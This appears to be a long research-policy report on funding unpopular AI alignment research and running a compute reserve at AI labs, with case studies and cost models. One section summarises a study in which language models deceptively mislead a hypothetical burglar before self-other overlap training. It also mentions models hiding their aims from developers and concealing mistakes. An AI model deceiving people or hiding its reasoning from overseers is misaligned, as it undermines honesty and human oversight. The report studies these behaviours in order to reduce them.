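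The popular directions may have more people too. The *Shallow review* lists more than 500 people working on what it calls iterative alignment, which means adjusting a model's behaviour by training it on its own outputs. Most of them work on the teams that prepare the labs' models for release. McAleese counted only 15 safety researchers at OpenAI, so he evidently left most such people out. Even with large corrections to these counts, agent foundations would remain tiny compared with interpretability.

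Researchers may avoid a direction because it is a bad one, so concentration alone doesn't show that the field has neglected anything good. The best evidence on what they think is now old. It comes from early 2024, when AE Studio asked about 125 alignment researchers how promising they found various directions. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that they were most excited about evaluations and interpretability and least excited about theoretical work. They also generally doubted that current research was on track to solve alignment, or that it covered the plausible approaches well.

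So the respondents thought the field was missing something, but they had a low opinion of the less popular approaches. If later alignment researchers feel the same way, many might support a reserve in principle but object to most of what it funded.

AE Studio favours neglected approaches and recruited respondents through posts on two online forums, so the sample is not ideal. The survey also asked how promising each direction was, which mixes the chance of success with the value of success. We can't tell from the answers whether researchers thought theory was unlikely to succeed or just preferred other work. AE Studio suspects researchers prefer evaluations and interpretability because progress there is more tangible, measurable and prestigious.

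Progress is hard to measure in some unpopular areas, such as research on preventing AI from causing suffering on a vast scale. *What is the alignment community thinking* reports that respondents to a community poll disagreed about how much priority this research deserves but agreed that it is difficult to identify what progress would look like. That makes it hard for a funder to tell a promising project in such an area from a hopeless one.

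### The Alignment Project

OpenAI calls the UK-led Alignment Project one of the largest dedicated funders of independent alignment research. Its first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute shortlisted 101 applications and announced 60 awards in February 2026.

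About one in eight applications to the Alignment Project passed the first stage, and about three in five of those won funding. An unusual idea that was rejected was therefore most likely rejected at the first stage, when reviewers had little information. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, from the UK AI Security Institute, allowed applicants 500 words on the problem and how they would solve it, 500 on what they would deliver and 200 on the budget. The timetable left one week between the deadline and the shortlist, though the institute may well have taken longer, since it announced the awards about three months later than planned.

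Reviewers for the UK AI Security Institute judged each application on its relevance, feasibility, innovation, usefulness in practice and team. Parts of this process help unusual research, because the institute wanted ideas that went beyond incremental improvements and welcomed people who had never worked on alignment. Its *Our priority research areas* also invited projects on problems it hadn't listed.

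The other criteria are harder for unpopular research to meet. Applicants had to show clear objectives, expected outcomes, tangible outputs and a team with a track record. The institute pays winners monthly in arrears if they report on their milestones, and at the end it checks whether they achieved all the agreed outcomes.

An idea with a 5 percent chance of working could still pass these tests. The applicant could promise to run a decisive experiment, which is feasible, without promising that it will succeed. But many strange ideas start out before anyone knows which experiment to run, which leaves the applicant with much less to put in the application.

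Each of the fund's backers could also score applications by its own criteria. The guidance allows for a single backer to fund a project that the others dislike, which would work like a golden ticket, but it also allows for a requirement of general support, which would work against unpopular projects.

OpenAI gave the fund £5.6 million, or about $7.5 million. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* argues that labs are well placed to do work that needs a lot of compute or access to the newest models, while independent teams should explore conceptual and "blue-sky" ideas that may not fit any lab's plans. But OpenAI says its money did not influence the selection and only increased the number of already vetted projects that the fund could support. The money therefore went to the next projects on the same list. Based on the evidence on near misses, that was probably a good use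 of it, but it wouldn't have funded an idea that reviewers had rejected outright.

The fund does seem open to unfashionable subjects. One grant went to a team led by the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, who study how rules and incentives could govern AI systems. Another went to Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, who are working on an optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model during training, designed to behave according to a known probability distribution. If it works at scale, researchers could better predict what kind of model a training run will produce. A third grant supports Scientist AI, an attempt by the non-profit LawZero to build a system that judges hypotheses but has as little agency as possible.

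These three projects are fairly unlike mainstream experiments on language models, but the people behind them are eminent. LawZero's founder, Yoshua Bengio, is one of the best-known researchers in AI and sits on the fund's advisory board. The institute also picked these projects to show its range, so the other 57 may be more ordinary. Finding out whether the process filters out unlikely ideas would require looking at the 740 or so rejected applications and the reasons reviewers gave.

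The choice of advisers may matter as much as the criteria. Two of the advisers, the theoretical computer scientists Andrea Lincoln and Shafi Goldwasser, praise research that seeks provable guarantees in their endorsements for the UK AI Security Institute. AE Studio's respondents ranked that kind of work near the bottom. Experts can disagree about whether a proposal is hopeless or sensible, so a funder can change which ideas get through review by changing the reviewers.

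DIGIT, a technology news site, reported at the fund's launch that it would include up to £5 million in cloud credits. Split equally among 60 projects, the full amount would give each about £83,000, or roughly 45,000 chip-hours at $2.50 an hour. A team could use that much compute to run many experiments on small models, but not to train a large one.

In *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the UK government promised in February 2026 that a second round of the Alignment Project would open that summer, but none has followed. By August, the UK AI Security Institute said on the fund's website that applications were closed and that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although it expected to offer other academic grants. A researcher who had spent the spring preparing an application could not write to a director instead, as an astronomer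 who misses Hubble's annual deadline can.

### Funders who can decide quickly

Other funders need fewer people to approve a grant. OpenAI launched a $10 million programme called Superalignment Fast Grants in December 2023, with support from the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. It offered grants of $100,000 to $2 million to academics, non-profits and individuals. It also offered graduate students a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half of it for compute and other research costs. Applicants proposed their own projects, but OpenAI chose the winners and named the research directions that most interested it, including interpretability and the use of weak models to supervise strong ones.

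Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). A typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. Twelve days after first talking to the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, the organisation approved an initial $10 million to help him set up an institute.

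An applicant with an odd idea therefore has to convince two people, which is about as close to personal discretion as a large funder gets. But Coefficient Giving uses this freedom mainly to move quickly on projects it feels confident about. It says it will keep rejecting many good proposals to prioritise its most important bets, and that staff time is its main constraint. Small, strange proposals are likely to fare worst under these conditions, as they probably did at NSF.

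Funders can address the shortage of staff by regranting, which means giving individuals their own budgets and letting them choose whom to support. The charity Manifund has done this for AI safety, mostly with modest sums. Regranting is the existing arrangement most like a discretionary reserve, because a regrantor can back an idea that nobody else likes. However, it usually provides cash, so recipients have to obtain the compute themselves.

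Fellowships at labs offer more help but less freedom. Anthropic's fellowship lasts about four months and has offered around $15,000 a month for compute, which would buy 6,000 chip-hours a month at $2.50 an hour. Anthropic's researchers propose projects, and fellows choose among them and help shape them. This is a good way to train people, but a fellow whose own idea doesn't interest any of the mentors will probably work on something else.

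Some newer schemes let researchers choose their own topics. In August 2026 Thinking Machines Lab, a smaller AI company, offered up to $50,000 in credits for safety research on models whose weights anyone can download. *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) suggests topics but deliberately leaves the list incomplete. The credits are for Tinker, the company's service for fine-tuning models, so recipients can change how a model behaves and not just ask it questions. The Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* offers grants, office space and compute, but gives priority to people who want to work in person at its hubs in San Francisco or Berlin.

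Someone with a cheap, unpopular experiment can apply to several funders that don't require a panel's approval. They have far fewer options if the experiment needs hundreds of thousands of chip-hours or access to the internals of a lab's newest model.

### Self-other overlap

AE Studio's best-known alignment idea comes from research on empathy. People's brains respond in partly similar ways when they feel pain and when they see someone else in pain. To deceive somebody, a system has to keep track of both what it knows and what the other person believes. The researchers reasoned that a model that represents others more as it represents itself might therefore deceive them less.

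Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*. They wrote pairs of nearly identical prompts, one about the model itself and one about somebody else. They ran both through the model and compared its activations, the numbers it computes internally, at a chosen layer. Then they trained the model to shrink the average squared difference:

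L = (1/n) × Σ (sᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here sᵢ is the model's i-th activation for the prompt about itself, oᵢ is the matching activation for the prompt about the other person, and n is the number of activations compared. The training includes no instruction to be honest.

In the main test, the model had to recommend one of two rooms to a would-be burglar called Bob. One room contained a valuable object and the other a cheap one, and the model had a reason to protect the valuable object. An answer counted as deceptive if it sent Bob to the room with the cheap object.

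| Model | Parameters | Deceptive answers before | Deceptive answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 7 billion | 73.6% | 17.2% |
| Gemma 2 | 27 billion | 100% | 9.3% |
| CalmeRys | 78 billion | 100% | 2.7% |

The smallest model showed no loss of general ability, and the larger two lost a little. The effects on deception are large for such a simple method, but their cause is less clear. The training prompts resembled the test, so the models may have learned something narrow about rooms and valuable objects. A model that confuses its own aims with Bob's would also look honest here, because it would name the room it would choose itself. Carauleanu and colleagues tried other scenarios, but all of them were short and artificial. Lying to a burglar is also very different from the behaviour people worry about most, in which a capable model hides its aims from its developers over many steps.

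AE Studio's own researchers produced most of the published evidence, so independent replications would be valuable. An ordinary replication wouldn't need much compute. The experiments adjusted a small set of added weights in existing models, which a university group could do on a few chips. Outsiders can't easily include the method in the training of a frontier model and test whether it still works after everything else the lab does to that model. That takes access and the cooperation of the people running the training. A reserve that gave AE Studio more chips would help with larger open models but wouldn't provide that access or cooperation.

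People have discussed the method a fair amount online, but it remains a niche interest. The *Shallow review* lists three outputs under its heading for AE Studio's neglected approaches. AE Studio replied in the comments that a language model appeared to have invented all three titles. The compilers had spent only about two hours on each entry, so errors aren't surprising, but an outside funder relying on that entry would have learned almost nothing about the work.

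### The Visible Thoughts Project

In November 2021 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, offered $1.2 million for transcripts of text adventure games in which the narrator also wrote down the thoughts behind each passage. MIRI hoped that a language model trained on them would write out its thoughts before continuing a story. If those thoughts shaped the text that followed, people could read them and perhaps edit them to change the model's behaviour.

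The obstacle was labour. MIRI wanted samples of about 1,000 steps, with each sample as long as a very long novel, and it offered $20,000 apiece for the first ten. Few people can write at that length to a strict format, and those who can need someone to manage them. Fine-tuning a model would have required some compute, but only after the data existed. MIRI does not seem to have published a model trained on the transcripts.

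In January 2022, Wei and colleagues at Google showed in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* that a large model would write out intermediate steps if a prompt contained a few worked examples. This made it unnecessary to commission novels for the project. Labs later trained models to reason at length before answering, and reading that reasoning for signs of misbehaviour is now a standard safety method.

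The Visible Thoughts project failed, and a reserve that had funded it would have had to record a loss. But its failure doesn't show that the underlying idea was bad. MIRI saw early that a model's written reasoning could be useful for safety, but chose a slow way to get it. The idea may not be fully right, though, because a model's written reasoning may leave out or misstate what actually drives its answer.

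### How interpretability became popular

Interpretability was once a marginal field too. In the mid-2010s, many machine-learning researchers regarded neural networks as black boxes, and only a few people tried to work out what individual parts of them did. Chris Olah, one of the most persistent, pursued this work at Google, then OpenAI, then Anthropic.

The early work needed a lot of patience but little compute. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues (2020) mostly studied an image-recognition network that Google researchers had published in 2014, so they didn't have to train a large model. They looked for units that responded to something recognisable, such as a curve or a dog's head, and traced how the network built complicated units from simpler ones.

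Language models were harder to interpret because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. In 2023 Anthropic's researchers trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to separate the activations of a tiny language model into more meaningful pieces. In 2024 they applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of the company's main models, and extracted up to 34 million of these pieces. Google DeepMind released a similar collection for its open Gemma 2 models that year and reported using more than a fifth of the compute used to train GPT-3.

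Olah's research needed a lot of compute only after smaller-scale work had persuaded people that the compute-intensive work was worth trying. His main advantage in the early years was probably that successive employers let him continue. He was also working at the labs when the research began to need their models.

This story is limited evidence because it features a direction that became popular, and other researchers have surely spent years on ideas that didn't work out. A direction can also become popular without succeeding. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders had done worse than simpler methods at detecting harmful intent in users' requests, and said it would give them lower priority. Interpretability had about 15 times as many people as agent foundations by McAleese's count, but researchers still disagree about how much it can contribute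 to safety.

### MIRI's agent foundations research

MIRI spent most of its research effort on mathematics. It argued that nobody understood goal-directed reasoning well enough to know what a safe superintelligent system would look like. It asked, for example, how a system that redesigns itself could trust its successor to keep the same goals, and how confident a reasoner should be in a mathematical statement that it has not yet had time to prove or disprove.

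MIRI made progress on the second question. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) describes a procedure for assigning probabilities to unproved statements, treating each probability as the price of a bet that pays out if the statement is true. The paper proves that no trader using an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits by trading at these prices while risking only a limited amount. The procedure is far too slow to use, but it shows that a reasonable solution exists.

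Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) first gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016, despite strong reservations about MIRI's research. Most of the technical advisers who had read MIRI's papers were unimpressed. In 2017 Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI another $3.75 million over three years, partly because an outside machine-learning researcher had reviewed its work on logical induction very favourably. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that its advisers were still sceptical on balance, but it had come to think the research had a real chance of being extremely valuable, particularly because it was so different from other safety work.

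This is the clearest example in alignment research of a funder knowingly backing work it thought unlikely to succeed. It also resembles a golden ticket, since one enthusiastic expert outweighed several doubtful ones.

In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would focus on policy and public communication, because it thought alignment research, including its own, was very unlikely to succeed before someone built a dangerous system. Its agent foundations researchers left that year. McAleese lists MIRI's technical work as closed in 2024 and counts eight people at three small groups that still do this kind of research.

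MIRI's researchers worked with whiteboards and proofs, so compute did not limit them. For several years they also had enough money, but they struggled to hire people who could make progress on such abstract questions. The larger difficulty was that the field moved towards huge neural networks, and nobody found a good way to connect theorems about idealised reasoners to systems trained on text. The research left some lasting concepts, such as corrigibility, a system's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. Any assessment of the research should include these concepts, though it's hard to say what they are worth.

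A reserve of chips would have been almost useless to MIRI in 2016. Researchers with similar interests might find one more useful today.

### Theory now needs compute

In July 2026 Coefficient Giving made its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, to Resolution, an organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that relies heavily on theory. Resolution had existed only since June, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026). It combines theory with experiments, and its research is closer to current AI systems than MIRI's was. But theory had been the least popular direction in AE Studio's survey two years earlier.

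AI systems have since become good enough to make nontrivial progress on theoretical problems, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Resolution also argues that theory gives an AI system more ways to check its work than experiments aimed at raising a score. A system can check whether a proof is valid, but it can raise a score without making anything safer. However, a valid proof can rest on assumptions that don't hold for real models, and checking those assumptions is much harder to automate.

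This kind of theory needs compute. Resolution wants to pay for large amounts of AI reasoning and for chips to run small and medium-sized experiments, but it plans no large training runs. Of the $160 million, $108 million is guaranteed, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much compute the work needs. Theorists could once work without compute, but they may now be at a serious disadvantage without a budget for AI assistance.

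Resolution didn't need a reserve to get started, because a funder backed it through an ordinary process within six weeks of their first conversation. Resolution had an experienced leader and a timely argument. A less established theorist with a stranger idea might hope for some of the money Resolution plans to pass on to outside researchers, but Resolution says only that this budget is small.

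## How a reserve for alignment research could be run and judged

A researcher whose idea needs a large model and who can't get outside funding has to persuade a lab to provide the compute. A lab that wanted to support such researchers would need rules for how much compute to reserve and who controls it. It would also need to decide in advance how to judge whether the reserve was worth keeping.

### The amount and the unit

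OpenAI never defined the unit of compute in its pledge, and chip-hours are a poor measure when a lab runs several generations of chips. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that labs log every hour of chip use and convert it to a common unit, such as an hour on Nvidia's H100 chip. A reserve could use the same unit, so that a lab couldn't count an hour on an old chip the same as an hour on a newer one.

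An experiment that needs 1,000 connected chips for four days uses 96,000 chip-hours, but it couldn't run on 96,000 chip-hours scattered across idle machines. The lab should therefore also promise some large blocks of connected chips and a normal place in the queue.

A reserve set as a fixed number of chip-hours is easy to check but soon becomes a trivial share of a lab's compute. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's bill for compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. If compute keeps growing fourfold a year, a fixed reserve would shrink to about a quarter of its original share within a year. A reserve set as a percentage would grow with the lab's compute, but it could outgrow the supply of ideas. At about $10 billion a quarter, a lab would spend $40 billion a year. Half a percent of that is $200 million, which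 would buy 80 million chip-hours at $2.50 each, enough for 800 experiments of 100,000 chip-hours. Few labs could find 800 unlikely ideas worth testing, or the people to test them.

Anthropic cautions that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, so its share of compute doesn't directly measure the effort put into it, the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). A first reserve can therefore be small, and it should promise researchers' time separately.

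### Who can cut it

The executives in charge of the lab's main plan always have an urgent use for more chips, so they shouldn't be able to take the reserve back mid-year. The lab could give the power to cut the reserve to its board or an outside trustee, and require that any cut be made at the start of a year and announced publicly.

This makes the lab less flexible. If it discovers a dangerous flaw in a released model, it may need every chip for a week. In that case, executives could borrow from the reserve. For example, they could take a million chip-hours in March as long as they returned 1.1 million by the end of June. Each loan would be recorded, so people could see if executives were borrowing every quarter.

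The lab also needs a rule for hours the manager doesn't use. If unused hours return permanently to the main plan, a busy or cautious manager can empty the reserve by doing nothing, much as NSF's officers left most of their allowance unused. Instead, the lab could use the idle chips for other work and return the same number of hours to the reserve later.

### Who chooses

| Who chooses | Gain | Cost |
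|---|---|---|
| One director, for several years | Can act within days and learn from earlier choices | One person's blind spots affect every award |
| Managers who rotate | A researcher whom one manager refuses can try the next | Managers may leave before their bets finish |
| Outsiders | Don't depend on the lab's leaders for promotion | Know less about the lab's models and need access to its secrets |
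| A lottery among eligible ideas | Has no favourites and creates a comparison group | Makes no use of anyone's judgment |

The evidence doesn't strongly favour any of these. Hubble's director rescued the supernova project, but only after refusing it once, and the rejected conference papers with a lone enthusiastic reviewer did no better than a random selection. A lab could sensibly start with two managers on overlapping two-year terms, either of whom could approve a small project alone, and allocate part of the reserve by lottery. It could then compare the two sets of projects to find out whether the managers chose better than chance.

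### Showing that an idea is unlikely

If the lab doesn't record what people thought of an idea beforehand, everyone will remember the successes as bold and the failures as obviously hopeless. The lab can prevent this with fairly little effort by asking about seven researchers, before a project starts, to separately estimate the chance that it will reach a stated result by a stated date. They also say how valuable that result would be and whether they would fund the project from the ordinary budget.

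An idea could qualify if the median estimate was 10 percent or less, or if none of the seven would fund it. The lab should record which condition each idea met, since an unfashionable idea may still have a good chance of working. The question about value keeps out ideas that are unlikely to succeed and wouldn't matter if they did.

Applicants could game this by setting an unrealistic goal. Almost any ordinary project looks like a long shot if success means eliminating deception from every model by March. Someone other than the applicant should therefore define success. The forecasters should also answer anonymously, because they may not want to call a colleague's idea hopeless.

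If seven forecasters each spend an hour on each of 120 ideas, the forecasts will take 840 hours, or nearly half a researcher's working year, but without them the lab can't show that its reserve is more than extra compute for the main plan. Getting the same forecasts for some ordinary projects would also be worthwhile, since nobody knows how often those succeed.

### When to stop and what to publish

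Each idea should get a small test before a full one, as with DARPA's seedlings. The researcher would write down beforehand which result would end the project. If the idea passes, someone other than the manager who chose it should decide whether to run the full test, because that manager will want to have chosen well.

Strict rules will end work on some ideas that needed a second attempt. The lab could allow one repeat when the test itself went wrong, for instance because of a bug in the training code. It should also avoid deadlines for using hours, and let researchers who stop early spend their remaining hours on another idea.

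Researchers would end each project, including abandoned ones, by writing a two-page account of whether the idea failed, the test was poor or they ran out of time. Other people could then avoid repeating the work, or spot a mistake in it. An honest account might reveal confidential details of an unreleased model, so the lab could delay publication or remove those details. An outside auditor should still be able to read the full version, because a lab might label results confidential when they are only embarrassing.

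### Keeping out capabilities research

An alignment reserve's compute could go to research that mainly makes AI more capable. Dean and Larsen would count any work that makes models more capable as capabilities research, even if it also makes them safer. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, also prefer a definition that is too broad to one that is too narrow, but they treat activities that use very little compute as negligible.

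That exemption makes sense for their aim of slowing AI progress by limiting the compute that labs spend on it, but it suits a reserve badly. The compute an experiment uses is a poor guide to what its result could do, since a 10,000-hour experiment might reveal a training trick that makes every later model cheaper.

But the strict definition would exclude a lot of good alignment research. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, would have failed the test because it made models more useful as well as better behaved. A milder check is to have a reviewer from outside the capabilities teams ask whether one of those teams would plausibly support the project from its own budget. If so, the project doesn't need the reserve. For the remaining doubtful cases, the reviewer could decide before the work starts who may see the results. Some risk would remain, because people often can't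 predict the results of an unusual experiment.

### A worked example

Suppose a lab spends $40 billion a year on compute, about Anthropic's rate in late 2026. It gives 4 percent, or $1.6 billion, to alignment, the same share that goes to research that doesn't make models more capable in one of Dean and Larsen's illustrations. The lab puts 1 percent of the $1.6 billion in a reserve. That $16 million buys 6.4 million H100-hours at $2.50 an hour. The lab also agrees to pay for the researchers' time.

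In January, 150 people inside and outside the lab each submit a two-page proposal. Reviewers remove 30 that are incoherent, already in the main plan or mostly about capabilities. The lab then splits the remaining 120 at random into two pools of 60. A manager chooses 30 proposals from one pool, and a lottery selects 30 from the other. Each of the 60 chosen proposals gets 10,000 chip-hours and one researcher for three months.

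One proposal comes from a researcher who thinks that training a model to predict its own mistakes will make it conceal fewer of them. Most of her colleagues expect the model to learn to admit only the mistakes its trainers can already detect. The forecasters give her idea a 2 percent chance of halving concealed mistakes in one of the lab's large models by the end of the following year. To earn a full test, she has to reduce concealed mistakes by 30 percent in a small model, on questions somebody else has written.

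She gets a reduction of 12 percent. The manager finds this intriguing and wants to continue, but someone else makes the decision and applies the rule. She publishes her two pages, including a guess that the method worked only on arithmetic, and spends her last three weeks on a different idea.

Most of the projects would end like hers. Suppose each of the 60 ideas has a 2 percent chance of working, and 80 percent of good ideas and 10 percent of bad ones pass the small tests. About seven ideas would go on to full tests, each taking 500,000 chip-hours and a year of one researcher's time. At $1 million per researcher per year, the costs are as follows.

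| Stage | Projects | Chip-hours | Researcher-years | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small tests | 60 | 600,000 | 15 | $16.5 million |
| Full tests | About 7 | 3.4 million | 7 | $15.4 million |
| Total | | 4.0 million | 22 | $31.9 million |

The lab can use the remaining 2.4 million hours to have a separate team repeat any success and to follow up on surprising results. Researchers account for about two-thirds of the cost, so a lab that promised only chips would leave out the more expensive part.

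On average, one year's ideas produce 0.96 successes, at about $33 million per success. The lab should go ahead only if it values a success more than that, and more than what the same people and chips would have achieved elsewhere. Even if every assumption is right, there is a 38 percent chance that a year's ideas produce no successes.

### Why a few results can't settle the matter

The chance that at least one of n independent bets succeeds, if each has a chance p, is

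1 − (1 − p)^n

The table compares a good reserve, whose bets each have a 2 percent chance of success, with a poor one, whose bets each have a 0.5 percent chance.

| Number of bets | Any success, at 2% each | Any success, at 0.5% each |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 33% | 10% |
| 50 | 64% | 22% |
| 100 | 87% | 39% |

Even the good reserve will probably have no successes after 20 bets, and it would need 149 bets to have a 95 percent chance of at least one. The poor reserve has about a 40 percent chance of having at least one success to report after 100 bets.

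These figures also hold only if the projects are independent, which they often won't be. Suppose 50 projects all rely on one theory of how models represent goals. The theory has a 10 percent chance of being right, and if it is, each project has a 20 percent chance of working. Each project still has a 2 percent chance overall, but the chance of any success falls from 64 percent to about 10 percent. A manager who likes one theory could easily build such a portfolio without noticing.

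In the first few years, the lab can mostly judge whether the reserve is running properly. It can check whether projects received their hours, whether failures were written up honestly, and whether the forecasters' predictions about the small tests were accurate. Good results on these checks would not show that the reserve was worth the money.

### A fair test

The two random pools in the example allow a better comparison than any of the older schemes has produced. In the lottery pool, chance alone decides which 30 ideas get support each year and which 30 don't. After two years there would be 60 of each. The lab could then ask all 120 applicants what became of their ideas and learn how many went ahead without its help.

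The other pool is for testing how well the manager chooses ideas. The manager and the lottery would start with equally good pools, so a difference in results would be evidence about the manager's skill. At the Volkswagen Foundation, by contrast, the lottery drew from ideas the jury had already passed over. Judges from outside the lab would read the project accounts without knowing whether the manager or the lottery chose each idea.

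Rare successes would still be a poor measure of whether the support helped. Suppose two of the 120 ideas in the lottery pool succeed, and the lab supported both. If the support made no difference, there would still be about a one in four chance that both successes were supported ideas. Five successes, all supported, would be fairly convincing, but at the success rate in this example the lottery would need more than ten years to produce five.

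The lab therefore needs to measure a more common outcome, such as whether a project gave a clear enough answer to change what another researcher did next. If 30 percent of supported ideas and 10 percent of unsupported ones led to such an answer, the lab would have nearly an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference with 60 ideas in each group. But a reserve exists to find rare large successes, and a manager who is good at producing clear answers may not be good at finding those.

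Neither comparison shows whether the lab should have used the compute for its ordinary alignment projects instead. To find out, the lab could randomly assign some equal blocks of chips and staff time either to the reserve or to the next project on its ordinary list. Judges would probably prefer the ordinary project in most cases, even if rare successes made the reserve worth more on average, so the lab would have to decide beforehand how much weight to give those successes.

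### If the experts are usually right

The reserve can be worthwhile even if nearly all the long shots it supports fail, as experts predicted, as long as the rare successes are valuable enough.

The objection is stronger if the forecasts are too high, and forecasters who enjoy strange ideas could easily overestimate the odds by a factor of ten. If the ideas in the example really had a 0.2 percent chance of working, each success would cost about $314 million instead of $33 million.

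The lab could at least find out whether the 2 percent estimates were right. If they were, the chance of 200 ideas producing no success would be only about 1.8 percent. A lab that had no success after 200 ideas, which would take a little over three years, should probably close the reserve or change the people who choose the ideas. Alignment also has less of a track record than astronomy, since many of its methods are only a few years old, so both the experts' doubts and the enthusiasts' hopes are less reliable.

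### Favouritism and publicity

A manager who can approve projects alone will tend to get requests from friends. The lab could log every request, including informal ones, cap what any team receives, and adopt conflict-of-interest rules like STScI's limits on its own staff. But a manager may favour former colleagues because they are good researchers. If former colleagues' projects do worse on average than the manager's other choices, the manager has probably held them to a lower standard. This check is rough, and with 30 choices a year it would take several years to detect anything but a large bias.

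It is harder to guard against a company running the reserve for publicity, because $32 million a year would be a small expense for one that spends $40 billion on compute. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that labs should regularly report how they use their compute and let outside auditors check the reports. Dean and Larsen suggest a report every two weeks that describes perhaps 30 safety and other non-capabilities projects, chosen at random with each project's chance of selection proportional to the compute it uses.

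This would be much better than OpenAI's pledge, but it wouldn't reveal that a reserve of this size was missing. The reserve is 1 percent of the alignment compute, so a sample of 30 would include at least one of its projects only about 26 percent of the time. It is also 0.04 percent of the lab's total compute, while Dean and Larsen hope to keep the error in a lab's figures to about 6 percent. The report would need a separate line for the reserve, and an auditor would need to be able to check the log for each project.

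Outside checks sometimes find problems. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed a risk report that Anthropic had published in February 2026. METR (2026) found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because the staff survey it cited provided little evidence about the level of risk. But labs can limit what auditors publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. An auditor of a reserve should have the right to publish at least the hours promised, the hours delivered and the number of projects, none of which would help a competitor much.

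### If powerful AI arrives soon

The full tests in the example finish about 18 months after the ideas come in, which some forecasters think may be too late. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this milestone as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent.

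Their largest piece of evidence was METR's report on Anthropic. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR found that AI capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, plausibly 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. METR also saw no bottleneck that would prevent a further speed-up.

Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that such AI arrives before 2028, and that alignment results are worthless once it arrives. A project that finishes in early 2028 then loses half its expected value, so the chance of success it needs to break even doubles. In this report's first example, that chance would rise from 2.5 to 5 percent. This would rule out many slow projects, including mainstream ones, so it counts more against slow research than against unlikely research.

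Short timelines can also make the alternatives to a reserve more valuable. Better monitoring of models that a lab already runs could prevent harm next month, and an engineer who leaves that work to test a strange theory may do less good. On the other hand, Lifland and colleagues say that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher. If they are right, the favoured approaches may also have a low chance of working in time, so a lab would give up less by trying an unlikely idea. Labs should be careful with this reasoning, because in desperation they could use it to justify almost any project.

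Planning around a single date would also be a mistake, because the forecasts have moved quickly. In the spring, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* reported that one forecaster's median date for fully automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland and colleagues say that even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4 percent chance to the acceleration that METR's report implied. They published quickly and warn of possible errors, and progress could again be faster or slower than they expect.

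Dean and Larsen favour a deliberate slowdown, which would also change the calculation. In their illustration, it cuts capabilities research from 66 percent of a lab's compute to 20 percent. Much of the freed compute goes to customers, but if some went to alignment, the strongest mainstream projects would need the reserve's chips less.

A lab starting in 2027 should run the reserve faster. It could accept ideas every month instead of every January, limit small tests to six weeks, and schedule chips for full tests before it knows which ideas will pass. It could still keep a few slow projects in case the forecasts are wrong.

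### Could AI agents make the bets cheap?

In the example, a small test costs $25,000 in chips and $250,000 in a researcher's time. If AI agents could do most of the researcher's work, a lab might test far more ideas, and choosing them well would matter less.

Agents already do a lot of the work in AI research. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), up from under 1 percent in February. According to IT之家, Claude at least collaborated on more than 90 percent of the work but did none of it fully autonomously. Anthropic used Claude models to rate about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, so the exact share is uncertain. The estimate also covers all AI research and development and doesn't directly measure the cost of an alignment experiment.

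METR's tests show that models are quickly getting better at the skills AI research needs, though progress is becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). METR rates a task by how long people take to finish it. In its original results, the length of task that models could manage doubled every four months, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). At that pace, models would need about 15 months to get from tasks that take a person a week to tasks that take three months. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found the doubling time robust, but calculated that errors in the human times could make those task lengths wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that large would shift any predicted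 date by nearly five months. Agents can be useful before they can manage a whole three-month experiment, because a researcher can divide it into shorter tasks.

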